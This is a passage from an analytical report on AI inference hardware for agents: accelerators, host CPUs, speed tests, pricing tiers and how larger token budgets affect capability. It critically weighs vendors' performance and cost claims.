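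Hadidi, by contrast, finds no robust advantage. *FastAFD* calculates output per GPU, which leaves out the added accelerators. Hadidi calculates how many requests a system can serve on time per kilowatt, counts the power of every chip, and lets the simpler split between prefill and decode use the best hardware too. In most of his estimates, the simpler split serves more requests per kilowatt. His measure is more relevant to an operator short of power. His results are also calculated rather than measured, and he wrote the study while working for other chip companies, though in his own time.

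SRAM chips can still be useful despite Hadidi's result. Nvidia says its three methods deliver roughly three to five times the performance of Rubin GPUs alone for a model with two trillion weights. That comparison shows the value of adding an LPX, whereas Hadidi asks whether a further split within decode adds anything. In his calculations, doubling memory bandwidth shortens the time per token by 39–49%, and doubling arithmetic speed by at most 1.8%.

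The last of Nvidia's methods is speculative decoding, with the small draft model on the LPX and the large model on the GPUs. Each rack keeps its own model's cache, so only the draft tokens and the results of checking them have to cross the link. Suppose the LPX drafts four tokens in 0.8 milliseconds and a Rubin GPU checks them in 1.4 milliseconds, the minimum time it needs to read 31 gigabytes. If the large model accepts three and replaces the fourth with its own choice, the agent gets four tokens in 2.2 milliseconds, or about 1,800 per second, compared with 710 without drafting. If the large model rejects the first token, the rest of the draft is useless, and the agent gets only one token in the same time, or about 450 per second. GPUs can also draft for themselves, so the LPX helps only if it drafts faster or makes it practical to use a better draft model.

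### Other designs

Other companies combine memory and links differently. The table's figures for Cerebras come from Tom's Hardware's report on Hot Chips. Those for Microsoft come from HotHardware's *Microsoft's Maia 300 AI Chip Aims To Make AI Cheaper And Faster* and dpa-AFX's *Microsoft Unveils Maia 300 AI Accelerator* (2026), and those for the TPU 8i Max come from Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. Tschand and colleagues describe the SambaNova design.

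| Design | Where decode reads the weights | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras CS4 | SRAM on chips the size of a whole wafer, 43 PB/s | Three wafers per rack; AMD GPUs do the prefill |
| SambaNova SN40L (predecessor of the SN50) | SRAM, with HBM and a large pool of DDR memory behind it | Keeps many models within reach |
| Microsoft Maia 300 | 288 GB of HBM, 18 TB/s | SRAM that software manages; 96 chips per rack, up to 12,288 on an Ethernet network |
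| Google TPU 8i Max | HBM, about 17.2 TB/s | Two TPU 8i chips in one package, with 768 MB of SRAM |
| Intel Crescent Island | LPDDR5X, a type of memory common in phones | Cheaper memory than HBM, but slower |
| Taalas HC1 | Nowhere: the weights are part of the circuits | Can run only the model it was built for |

Cerebras reduces the delay of sending data between chips by making a single chip from a whole silicon wafer, which would normally be cut into dozens of processors. Most data therefore never leave the chip. Nvidia objects that the delay returns once a model or its context outgrows the wafer. Cerebras advertises 2,000 times the memory bandwidth of a Rubin chip, but that compares its system with a single GPU. Its bandwidth is only about 27 times that of an NVL72 rack, which has 1.6 petabytes per second.

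The Maia 300 and the TPU 8i Max are closer to ordinary GPUs. According to the decode formula, either could generate 550 to 580 tokens per second for a single agent running a 31-gigabyte model, compared with 710 for Rubin. They are more useful for serving many agents at once. Microsoft claims the Maia 300 produces 40% more tokens per megawatt than competing GPUs, and Google stresses that the 8i Max fits twice the silicon into the same rack space.

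A chip with the model's weights fixed in its circuits doesn't need to read them from memory. The KV cache still needs memory, and the owner can't update the chip when a better model appears. Hadidi's catalogue of 39 accelerators lists the Taalas HC1, a chip of this kind, as speculative, with projected specifications.

Flexibility helps even with more conventional chips. Hadidi calculates that operators who commit to hardware and a fixed division of work before knowing which models they will run lose a median of 36% of the achievable performance. Redividing the work on the same hardware cuts the loss to 9%.

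### Is an "agentic" chip a technical category?

Nearly all of these products are marketed with the word "agentic". ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*, for example, describes the TPU 8i as built from the ground up for swarms of agents. Google's own account is more modest. The company says that it foresaw growing demand for inference several years ago, that the rise of agents then favoured separate chips for training and serving, and that "both chips can run various workloads". Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes the 8i as optimised for inference and reinforcement learning.

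The main features are also older than today's agents. The LPU descends from a processor that Groq described in 2020. XPU.pub's *Google TPUv8* identifies Boardfly as a variation on dragonfly, a classic network design for supercomputers. It also notes that Nvidia has long had hardware for collective operations, which the company first added for scientific computing.

These features speed up any inference in which a person or program waits for each token. Tschand and colleagues mention spoken conversation, where a late reply disrupts the exchange, and coding agents that a user supervises. They add that for agents working in the background, low cost matters more than low latency. An LPX is therefore of little use to some agents but could help a voice assistant that never calls a tool.

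The label "built for agents" only loosely describes the chips in Google's two newest systems. Google markets both the 8tx and the 8i Max for agents, but the 8tx contains the training chip and the 8i Max contains two chips Google had already announced. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Challenges Nvidia With Two New Specialised TPU Systems* (2026), Google calls them new systems, not new chips. A new chip takes years to design, whereas a system combines existing chips with different packaging, networks and storage.

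"Agentic" thus describes the intended customers more than the chip. Agents' more specific demands, such as keeping caches through long pauses for tools, mainly affect the design of the software and memory around the accelerator. Google's TPU Sync moves KV caches from HBM to the host computer's memory within milliseconds, and its Agent Compute Engine pauses idle sessions and sets their working memory aside until the agent needs it again.

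## Do agents need a new kind of CPU?

Chipmakers also sell CPUs for agents. In March 2026 Arm, which had until then only licensed its designs to other companies, announced its first processor, the AGI CPU. Nvidia, AMD and Intel have presented competing chips. An agent needs CPUs to host the accelerators and to run its tools, usually inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where a bad command can't damage anything else.

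### Feeding the accelerators

The host CPU receives each request, splits its text into tokens, decides which requests go into the next batch and starts each step of the GPUs' work. In *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference*, Chung, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured the slowdown when the CPU has too few cores.

The KV cache saves the GPUs most of the work on an agent's context, but the host CPU still has to tokenize the whole context at every turn, because common serving software does this before it looks up what is in the cache. With 256 new tokens per turn, tokenization took up to about 80% of the time to the first token when many long requests arrived together.

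In the main experiment, Chung and colleagues ran three open models on four or eight H100 GPUs. They loaded the server with requests of up to 114,000 tokens and timed a short request sent alongside them. They varied the number of CPU cores from one more than the number of GPUs to eight per GPU. With plenty of cores, the first token of the short request arrived 1.47 to 7.11 times as fast as with the fewest. Some of the machines with few cores returned no response within 200 seconds.

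The delay spreads because each exchange of results between the GPUs waits for the slowest GPU. If the CPU starts one GPU's work a millisecond late, the other seven wait for that millisecond. With 6 CPU cores instead of 32, the GPUs' arithmetic took almost the same time, but the exchanges took 3.47 times as long. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool counts waiting GPUs as busy, so an operator can easily miss the problem.

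Better software only partly makes up for having too few cores. With a faster tokenizer, the largest model no longer timed out on the fewest cores at 16 requests per second, but its first token still took 2.13 times as long as it did with plenty of cores. At 28 requests per second, the server timed out again.

Adding CPU cores is a cheap remedy. Chung and colleagues estimate that 16 extra virtual cores would add about 1.5% to the price of an eight-GPU server on Amazon's cloud. They see a risk of slowdown below four to eight cores per GPU, and the Amazon server already comes with up to 24 virtual cores per GPU. The shortage mostly affects people who rent part of a shared machine. On one university cluster, some users had requested a single core for four or eight GPUs. The test machines had ordinary Intel Xeon processors, and adding more of the same cores removed most of the delay. But the study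 provides little evidence about decode, because each request in the background load produced only one token.

### Running the tools

The speed of each core could matter more for tools, since a test suite or compiler often has to finish before the model can continue. Adiletta, Ji and colleagues tested this on an Intel Core i9-14900KS, a desktop processor with eight fast cores, in *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026). They recorded a coding agent's work on 39 Terminal-Bench tasks and replayed it, so every run had the same tool calls. They replaced the model's response time with a simulated delay, which they subtracted from the results. They then changed one property of the machine at a time.

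| Change to the machine | Median CPU-side time per task, one agent (s) | Median CPU-side time per task, eight agents (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Core clock from 2.5 to 5.5 GHz | 12.05 → 10.28 | 17.42 → 12.99 |
| Clock of the shared cache and internal links from 1 to 4 GHz | 10.94 → 10.38 | 14.75 → 13.35 |
| Cores from 1 to 8 | 11.09 → 10.70 | – |
| Memory data rate doubled | 10.59 → 10.70 | – |

Core speed had the largest effect, but more than doubling it cut a lone agent's CPU-side time by only 15%. (The study's reported speedup of 1.154 is slightly smaller than its medians imply.) With eight agents running, it cut that time by 25%. If tools take 28.7% of an agent's running time, the highest share Yuan and colleagues measured, a 15% cut in tool time shortens the whole task by only about 4%.

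This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. Nvidia uses the same law to argue for fast CPUs, because as GPUs get faster, the CPU's work limits the speed of the whole job.

Extra cores did little for one agent, probably because most of its commands run one after another, but they are useful for running more agents. Eight agents on eight cores averaged 29.0 seconds of CPU-side time per task, compared with 25.4 seconds for one agent on one core, so the eight cores did about seven times as much work in the same time. Some tasks can also use several cores at once. Adiletta and colleagues cite an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which going from two to eight cores cut the delay by a factor of 13 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches.

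These results come from one desktop chip and only from coding tasks, but they suggest that operators should look for fast cores to make each agent finish sooner and for many cores to run more agents.

### The processors on sale

The new server chips split the same way. The figures below for the AGI CPU come from Arm, those for Vera from Nvidia, and those for AMD's sixth-generation EPYC processors, code-named Venice, from the Tom's Hardware article *AMD’s 256-core Epyc 9996 ‘Venice’ claims up to a 3.4x jump*. Intel (2026) has published core and memory figures for Diamond Rapids, but not its clock speed or power. For every chip except Arm's, bandwidth per core is the maximum total bandwidth divided by the number of cores.

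| Processor | Cores | Top clock (GHz) | Memory bandwidth per core (GB/s) | Power (W) | Maximum power per core (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm AGI CPU | 136 | 3.5 | 6 | 300 | 2.2 |
| AMD EPYC 9996 | 256 | 4.1 | 6.3 | 600 | 2.3 |
| Intel Diamond Rapids | up to 256 | – | 6.3 | – | – |
| Nvidia Vera | 88 | – | 13.6 | 250–450 | 5.1 |
| AMD EPYC 9686F | 96 | 5.0 | 16.7 | 500 | 5.2 |

Vera and the 96-core EPYC have more than twice the bandwidth per core of the other three, and their cores use more than twice as much power as the cores in Arm's CPU or the 256-core EPYC. AMD sells both types in the same product line and markets the whole line for agents, so the label "built for agents" is as imprecise for CPUs as it is for accelerators.

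It is unclear how much agents gain from the extra bandwidth. Doubling the memory rate made no useful difference in the desktop test, but even at the lower rate the lone agent probably had about 38 gigabytes per second to itself. That is more than twice what any of these chips provides per core. Adiletta and colleagues did not repeat the memory test with eight agents, which would have been closer to conditions on a busy server.

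Clock speed alone is also a poor guide to a core's speed, because some cores do more in each tick. Michael Larabel of the Linux site Phoronix ran the first outside tests of Vera. HotHardware reports that Vera beat AMD's EPYC 9575F, a fast chip of the previous generation, by about 11% on average and Intel's Xeon 6980P by 55%. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers restricted access to Vera CPU*, Nvidia limited the tests to Vera's intended uses and held them at its headquarters, and Larabel couldn't measure power.

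AMD later compared its own chips with Vera on SPEC CPU 2026, a standard benchmark. It reports that the 256-core EPYC does 2.2 times the work of a Vera, and that a core of the 96-core version is 1.2 times as fast as a Vera core. By these figures, each core of the larger EPYC is about three-quarters as fast as a Vera core. But at 600 watts for the larger EPYC and 450 for Vera, the EPYC does about 1.65 times as much work per watt. For a company with thousands of agents and a fixed power supply, that could be worth more than finishing each task a few percent sooner.

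### What the vendors' claims rest on

Arm's headline claim is that a rack of its AGI CPUs delivers more than twice the performance of a rack of the latest x86 servers, which use Intel or AMD processors. Awad's *Announcing Arm AGI CPU* states in the small print that the figure is based on Arm's internal estimates, and it doesn't name the competing chip or the workloads. A later Arm text weakens the claim from "more than 2x" to "up to 2x".

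Nvidia claims Vera runs agents' sandboxes more than 1.8 times as fast as its competition. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts*, that figure comes from a benchmark suite in which Vera leads AMD's EPYC 9755 by just 3% overall.

Some of AMD's evidence is no better. In *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance*, AMD claims that a rack of its 256-core chips has 3.3 times the performance of a Vera rack with the same power. According to its description of the method, AMD did not test a Vera for this, but multiplied results for Vera's predecessor, Grace, by 1.63, a factor from the Phoronix tests. AMD (2026) also claims the most agents per watt, but it counts threads (tasks a chip can run at once) instead of agents. For that comparison, it puts the 256-core chip at 400 watts, while Tom's Hardware lists 600.

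AMD has published a direct test in which it replayed five kinds of agent on several processors. The 256-core chip had 1.5 times the throughput of its 192-core predecessor, but it also has a third more cores, so throughput per core rose only about 12%.

OpenAI paired its first accelerator, Jalapeño, with AMD's Turin, the ordinary server processor that came before Venice, which shows that a leading AI company could do without a host CPU marketed as "agentic". Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, told Tom's Hardware that the choice was "pragmatic" because Turin did what OpenAI needed, its partners had some experience with it, and Vera as a standalone chip was less mature. His reasons were risk and speed of development, so the choice doesn't show that Turin is the faster chip. OpenAI may decide differently for other work. It is a launch partner for Arm's AGI CPU, which it expects to use to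 coordinate large AI workloads.

### How many cores per accelerator?

Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, says that data centres have moved from one CPU for every eight GPUs to one for every four, and that the ratio could reach one to one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's multi-billion-dollar Graviton deal highlights intensifying CPU shortages in AI infrastructure*. AMD's new Helios rack also has one for every four, with 18 CPUs and 72 GPUs. But these ratios don't account for the number of cores in each CPU. If every CPU in a Helios rack had 256 cores, there would be 64 cores per GPU, eight times the upper end of the range below which Chung and colleagues see a risk. That should be plenty for feeding the GPUs, so any further growth in CPU demand would have to come mainly from tools. AMD's *Agentic AI Changes the CPU/GPU Equation* (2026) accordingly argues for separate racks of CPU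 servers as well as more CPUs inside GPU servers.

The number of CPU cores needed for tools depends on how much of an agent's time the tools take. Suppose 64 agents are using the model on one accelerator at any moment, and tools take a share *s* of each agent's running time. On average, another 64 × *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) agents are running tools. At the 28.7% used above, that is about 26 agents, which need about 26 cores if each keeps one core busy. A tool that is waiting for a website needs less than one core, while a large compilation can use many.

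Arm expects much higher demand for CPU cores. Its chief executive, Rene Haas, says data centres typically need 30 million cores per gigawatt of capacity today and will need 120 million with agents. If each accelerator and its supporting equipment draw two kilowatts, that is a rise from 60 to 240 cores per accelerator. Arm sells CPUs, so it has a commercial interest in a high forecast. Even in Arm's own chips, 120 million cores would draw about 265 megawatts, more than a quarter of the gigawatt. In Vera chips at full power, they would draw over 600 megawatts. If demand came anywhere near this level, most operators would have to choose energy-efficient cores over the fastest ones.

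The evidence so far favours more cores over a new kind of CPU. Fast cores are worth paying for when someone is waiting for an agent that compiles or tests a lot of code, but fast versions of ordinary server chips can also meet that need. Meta helped Arm develop the AGI CPU, but for its agents it has also agreed to use tens of millions of cores of Graviton5, Amazon's general-purpose cloud processor. Both chips use the same core design, Arm's Neoverse V3. Buyers' more immediate problem is supply, since the wait for a server CPU has grown from about two weeks to roughly six months.

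## How much sooner does an agent finish on these chips, and at what price?

The fastest new accelerators generate text more than ten times as fast as the services most agents use today. Agents' tasks speed up by less, because their tools take as long to run as before. OpenAI charges two to six times its ordinary price for the extra speed, depending on the service and the date.

### The speed tests

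Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second with Gemma 4 on the Groq 3 LPX, a speed that NVIDIA says is four times that of the nearest alternative. Pixel Magazine's *Groq 3 da Nvidia dispara tokens* (2026) reports that this alternative, a Cerebras system, produced 882 tokens per second with the same model and the same 100,000 tokens of context.

However, Nvidia's result came from a private endpoint before the product's release, while its competitors' results came from live public services, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production*. A public service usually shares each machine among many customers, which slows the output for each of them. The fourfold lead therefore reflects differences in both the chips and their load, and nobody has published a test that separates the two.

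Gemma 4 is also a small model. For larger models, the best independently measured result is from Cerebras. In May 2026, Artificial Analysis measured Cerebras at 981 tokens per second on Kimi K2.6, an open mixture-of-experts model with a trillion weights. Cerebras (2026) says this is 6.7 times as fast as the fastest GPU-based cloud service and 23 times as fast as the median provider, which implies about 146 and 43 tokens per second for those two. Cerebras also used a private endpoint, so the same caution applies to its lead as to Nvidia's.

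Cerebras reports an even larger gain for a complete response. With 10,000 tokens of input, its system took 5.6 seconds to read the prompt, reason and write a 500-token answer, while the official Kimi service took 163.7 seconds. This 29-fold difference reflects the slowness of the official service more than Cerebras's advantage over the best GPUs. At 981 tokens per second, writing the answer takes only half a second, so the rest of the time must have gone mainly to reading the prompt and reasoning.

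OpenAI was the first to offer one of its leading models at a similar speed. Its *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times as fast as OpenAI's Standard service. These figures imply that Standard runs at about 54 tokens per second. NVIDIA gives a similar speed, about 60 tokens per second, for today's most popular agent tools.

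| Hardware | Model | Output speed (tokens/s) | Source of the figure | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groq 3 LPX | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 3,431 | Artificial Analysis | Private |
| Cerebras | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 882 | Artificial Analysis | Public |
| Cerebras | Kimi K2.6, 1 trillion weights | 981 | Artificial Analysis | Private |
| Cerebras | GPT-5.6 Sol | up to 750 | OpenAI | Selected customers |

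The LPX has no comparable result for a large model. Nvidia's figures for a model with two trillion weights are projections based on a hypothetical larger version of an open model with 120 billion weights.

### From faster text to a finished task

Amdahl's law converts these speeds into time saved. If a share *f* of the agent's time becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, then:

total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*)

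The table applies the formula to the range of tool shares that researchers have measured. The two lowest shares are the minimum and maximum from Yuan and colleagues' benchmark runs, 59.8% comes from the developers' logs that Zhu and colleagues studied, and 88% comes from Raj and colleagues' chemistry agent. In one column, the model becomes 14 times as fast, which is OpenAI's figure for Ultrafast. In another, it becomes 57 times as fast, which is the increase from Nvidia's 60 tokens per second to the LPX's 3,431.

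| Share of time in tools | Model 2.5 times as fast | Model 14 times as fast | Model 57 times as fast | Model instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4 | 11.1 | 26.9 | 50 |
| 28.7% | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 59.8% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 88% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first large increase in the model's speed, unless tools take very little of the time. An agent that spends 28.7% of its time in tools finishes in about a third of the time when the model is 14 times as fast. Tools then take up 85% of the remaining time, and doubling the model's speed again would make the task only 8% faster. Faster tools would help more at that point, but in the CPU tests, faster cores sped up tools only modestly.

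This casts doubt on Nvidia's claim, reported in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia’s dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* (2026), that being four times as responsive as rival platforms lets agents finish tasks in minutes instead of hours. If a task takes two hours on a rival platform and tools take 28.7% of that time, running the model four times as fast cuts the total to 56 minutes. Without tools, the task would take half an hour. Going from several hours to a few minutes would require a much slower platform to begin with and a task that consists almost entirely of writing.

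The table's estimates are also optimistic because they apply the speed-up to all of the model's time. In the Codex logs of Zhu and colleagues, the first token of a typical step arrives after about three seconds, and the model then writes for about three more. If only the writing becomes 14 times as fast, the whole step becomes about 1.8 times as fast.

In *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, Er (2026) reports that Cerebras tested GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex on complete tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional knowledge work. The agent finished the tasks 5.6 times faster on the Ultrafast service than on the Standard one, and Cerebras found no loss of quality.

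By Amdahl's law, if Ultrafast was 14 times as fast, this result means that 88% of the time on Standard must have gone to work that Ultrafast sped up, and 12% to everything else. If Ultrafast was less than 14 times as fast, the share for everything else must have been below 12%. Tools therefore took little time in this test, as in most of Yuan and colleagues' benchmark runs but not in the developers' logs. If the wait for the first token had taken half the time on Standard and Ultrafast hadn't shortened it, the total speedup would have been less than twofold. So either Ultrafast shortened that wait too, or the agent wrote far more per step than developers' agents usually do.

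The GDPval result comes from Cerebras, which sells the hardware, but it compares the same model at two speeds, so it is more informative than the company's other test. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast answered the 2,500 expert-level academic questions in Humanity's Last Exam in about 11 hours, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours. The sevenfold difference can't be credited to the chip alone, because the two models ran in different harnesses and may write very different amounts before they answer.

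### Why fast tokens cost more

An operator pays for a machine by the hour, however many tokens it produces, so small batches make each token expensive. The table adds the cost per token to the earlier upper limits for Gemma 4 on one TPU 8i, assuming the chip costs $5 an hour, a round number chosen for illustration. A different price would change all the costs in proportion.

| Agents on the chip | Speed per user (tokens/s) | Cost per million output tokens |
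|---|---|---|
| 128 | 50 | $0.22 |
| 64 | 85 | $0.26 |
| 16 | 177 | $0.49 |
| 1 | 268 | $5.18 |

Reducing the batch from 128 agents to 16 makes each agent 3.5 times as fast and each token 2.3 times as expensive, which many customers would accept. Going from 16 agents to one makes the agent only 51% faster but each token more than ten times as expensive. An operator can therefore sell moderately faster service on an ordinary chip by shrinking batches, but very fast service on the same chip quickly becomes uneconomic.

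SRAM machines can go well beyond 268 tokens per second, but a single copy of a model takes up a lot of hardware. Cerebras stores Kimi K2.6 at four bits per weight, or about 500 gigabytes, and Er gives the memory of one wafer as 44 gigabytes, so the weights alone need at least 12 wafers. Each wafer holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next. One agent's token therefore occupies only part of the system at a time, and the other wafers can work on other agents' tokens. Such a machine can serve about as many agents as it has stages without slowing any of them much, but it wastes capacity when it serves fewer.

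The economics of the LPX are still unclear. At the measured speed, a rack serving one request at a time would produce 12.4 million tokens an hour. If customers paid $10 per million tokens, its 256 chips would earn $124 an hour. Pixel Magazine reports that Nvidia had not said what the rack costs, and Nvidia has not published how much each agent slows down when many share the system. An operator would need both figures to set a price.

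### What buyers pay

OpenAI sells the same models at several speeds. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* promises up to 2.5 times the Standard speed for GPT-5.6 Sol and guarantees more than 80 tokens per second 99% of the time. OpenAI's *Fast mode* lists the price as twice the Standard rate, or $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, rising to $16 and $60 for long contexts. The higher rates for long contexts fit the way decode works, since each agent's larger cache leaves less memory and bandwidth for the others.

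The batch calculation gives a similar trade-off between price and speed, so a service like Fast mode doesn't require a special chip. The market price of speed varies a good deal, though. Activant Capital, an investment firm, reports that Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a fast version of Claude Opus 4.6, which was at first 2.5 times as fast as the normal version and later only about 1.75 times as fast. Prices therefore reflect demand and scarce capacity as well as the cost of serving a request.

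OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from late 2026, covers the newer GPT-6.2 Sol. The prices below are in dollars per million tokens.

| Service for GPT-6.2 Sol | Input | Output | Output price relative to Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background, finished within 8 hours | 1.20 | 6.00 | 0.6 |
| Background, finished within 2 hours | 1.40 | 7.00 | 0.7 |
| Standard | 2.00 | 10.00 | 1 |
| Fast | 4.00 | 20.00 | 2 |
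| Ultrafast, until 28 February 2027 | 6.00 | 30.00 | 3 |
| Ultrafast, from 1 March 2027 | 12.00 | 60.00 | 6 |

From March, a customer in a hurry will pay ten times as much for the same model's tokens as one who can wait eight hours. Requests that can wait cost less to serve because the operator can run them in large batches or at night, when demand is low.

The price of a completed task depends on how the agent uses its tokens. Take the earlier example of an agent that works for 50 turns and adds 1,000 tokens to its context in each, and suppose it writes 15,000 tokens in all. With the KV cache intact, it reads 1,225,000 tokens from the cache at $0.10 per million and 50,000 new ones at $2.50 per million, the rate for input that OpenAI keeps for 30 minutes. The total is about $0.40 on Standard:

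- cached input: $0.12
- new input: $0.13
- output: $0.15

Ultrafast multiplies all three rates by the same factor, so the task costs $1.19 until the end of February and $2.39 afterwards. The cached input costs more too, although faster decode does little to shorten the time the agent spends reading.

Whether Ultrafast is worth the price depends on who or what is waiting for the result. If Standard writes 54 tokens per second and tools take 28.7% of the time, the task takes about six and a half minutes. If Ultrafast is 14 times as fast as Standard with this model, as it is with GPT-5.6 Sol, the task takes a little over two minutes. Each hour of waiting saved then costs about $11 at the introductory price and $28 at the later one. That is less than a programmer's time usually costs, so Ultrafast makes sense for a programmer who would otherwise sit idle. For an agent that works overnight, the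 extra speed is useful only if other work depends on the result.

Without the cache, the agent on Standard would have to process its whole context again at every turn, at the ordinary input rate. The task would take longer and cost $2.70, more than the later Ultrafast price with the cache intact. For this kind of agent, software that keeps the cache saves more than any of the discounts in the table.

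### Speed from a smaller model

Before Ultrafast, OpenAI's customers could get similar speeds only by using a weaker model. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which Neowin's *OpenAI introduces GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark, an ultra-fast coding model powered by Cerebras* describes as a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex for real-time coding. Spark wrote more than 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras's Wafer Scale Engine 3. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* calls it OpenAI's first GPT model that doesn't run on Nvidia hardware.

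Part of that speed came from the model's smaller size. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux as saying the company later made Spark about 30% faster, bringing it above 1,200 tokens per second. Sottiaux mentioned no new hardware, so the gain may well have come from software.

OpenAI claimed that Spark was still highly capable, but Activant Capital says its use is limited to simple tasks. When OpenAI announced Ultrafast, it acknowledged that real-time speed had until then typically meant choosing a smaller or more specialised model. Six months after Spark, the full GPT-5.6 Sol ran at up to 750 tokens per second on hardware from the same company as Spark's. That is slower than Spark, but customers no longer had to give up the better model to get real-time speed.

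A fast, weak model can also lose its time advantage if it makes more mistakes. Suppose it writes 20 times as fast as the full model, which spends 28.7% of its time in tools. If both need the same number of turns, the weak model finishes in about a third of the time. If it needs twice as many turns, it takes about two-thirds of the time, because it also makes twice as many tool calls. With more than about three times as many turns, it finishes later than the full model. Gaps this large do occur. On one benchmark in Yuan and colleagues' study, Gemma needed six times as many turns without reasoning as with it.

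### What makes prices fall

Better chips can lower the price of a token, but so can better software, smaller models or a lower profit margin. OpenAI's price cuts in the summer of 2026 show how hard it is to attribute a lower price to chips. On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% and GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on its developer forum. In August, a promotion cut GPT-5.6 Sol's output price from $30 to $20 per million tokens.

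OpenAI cut the prices of existing models, so the cuts didn't depend on a smaller model. New chips are also unlikely to be the main cause. If OpenAI had moved all its models to cheaper hardware, the prices of Terra and Luna should have fallen by similar amounts. It may have moved only Luna, but software written for Luna or a decision to accept less profit would explain the difference between the two cuts equally well.

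In September, OpenAI replaced Luna and Sol with GPT-6 versions at half the price or less. By then, Luna's output price had fallen from $6.00 to $0.50 in under eight weeks, too little time to replace most of a company's accelerators. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the new prices to improvements in inference and caching. The inference improvements could include hardware, but caching is mainly software and memory management. The new models may also be smaller.

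Google claims that the TPU 8i delivers 80% better performance per dollar than the previous generation, which would cut the hardware cost of a token by 44%. That is slightly less than the halving of Sol's price in September and much less than the twelvefold fall in Luna's.

Longer price records also attribute a limited share of the fall in AI prices to chips. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score with frontier models fell by a factor of five to ten per year. To isolate the effect of algorithms, the study looked only at open models, which limits the effect of changing profit margins, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. Better algorithms accounted for a factor of about three per year. If that also holds for the frontier models, hardware and margins together contributed a factor of roughly 1.7 to 3.3, and chips alone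 contributed less.

New chips may improve fast service by more than these averages. StorageReview reports Nvidia's claim that its Vera Rubin rack produces up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as its predecessor when coding agents have 140,000 tokens of context. This figure is a maximum and excludes the price of the rack. But Nvidia says the advantage grows with the speed each user receives, as expected given the cost of small batches. New accelerators should therefore reduce the extra charge for speed more than they reduce the price of tokens that nobody is waiting for.

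## How could faster or cheaper inference make AI more capable?

A faster chip could lead to more capable AI in three ways, although it does not make a given model more capable. Users could let a model work longer on a task or make more attempts at it. Developers could train models with more reinforcement learning. AI systems that do research could improve the next generation of models sooner.

### Letting the same model work longer

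In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how much agents gain from a larger token budget. It gave agents up to 50 million tokens for each hacking task. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from large budgets.

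A larger budget also lengthens the time horizon. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the best models' horizon on such tasks, at an 80% success rate, grows from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. If every doubling of the budget in that range has the same effect, each doubling multiplies the horizon by about 1.6. Google claims that the TPU 8i delivers 80% more performance per dollar. If that gave a user 80% more tokens for the same money, a 2-hour horizon would then lengthen to about 2.9 hours.

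Money hardly limits the token budget for these tasks, although this calculation assumes it does. In the 50-million-token tests, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, while 14 hours of an expert's time costs far more. The testers chose the lower limit, and anyone who wants the longer horizon can already pay for it. Cheaper tokens should matter more for longer work, because AISI finds that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions.

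The gains flatten at different points for different tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much more inference compute than usual on five benchmarks. The last column below, calculated from their results, shows the gains on a common scale.

| Benchmark | Usual and extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
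|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

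All six models stopped improving within the first 16,000 tokens on HealthBench but were still improving at 10 million tokens on Terminal-Bench. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while the newer ones generally kept gaining, though this result is based on only 12 problems.

Performance can also stop improving with more tokens because little of the task is left. AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was still improving on simulated attacks against company networks when it reached a limit of 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues tested a newer version on one of these networks, and its performance levelled off before the limit, when it had completed most of the 32 steps.

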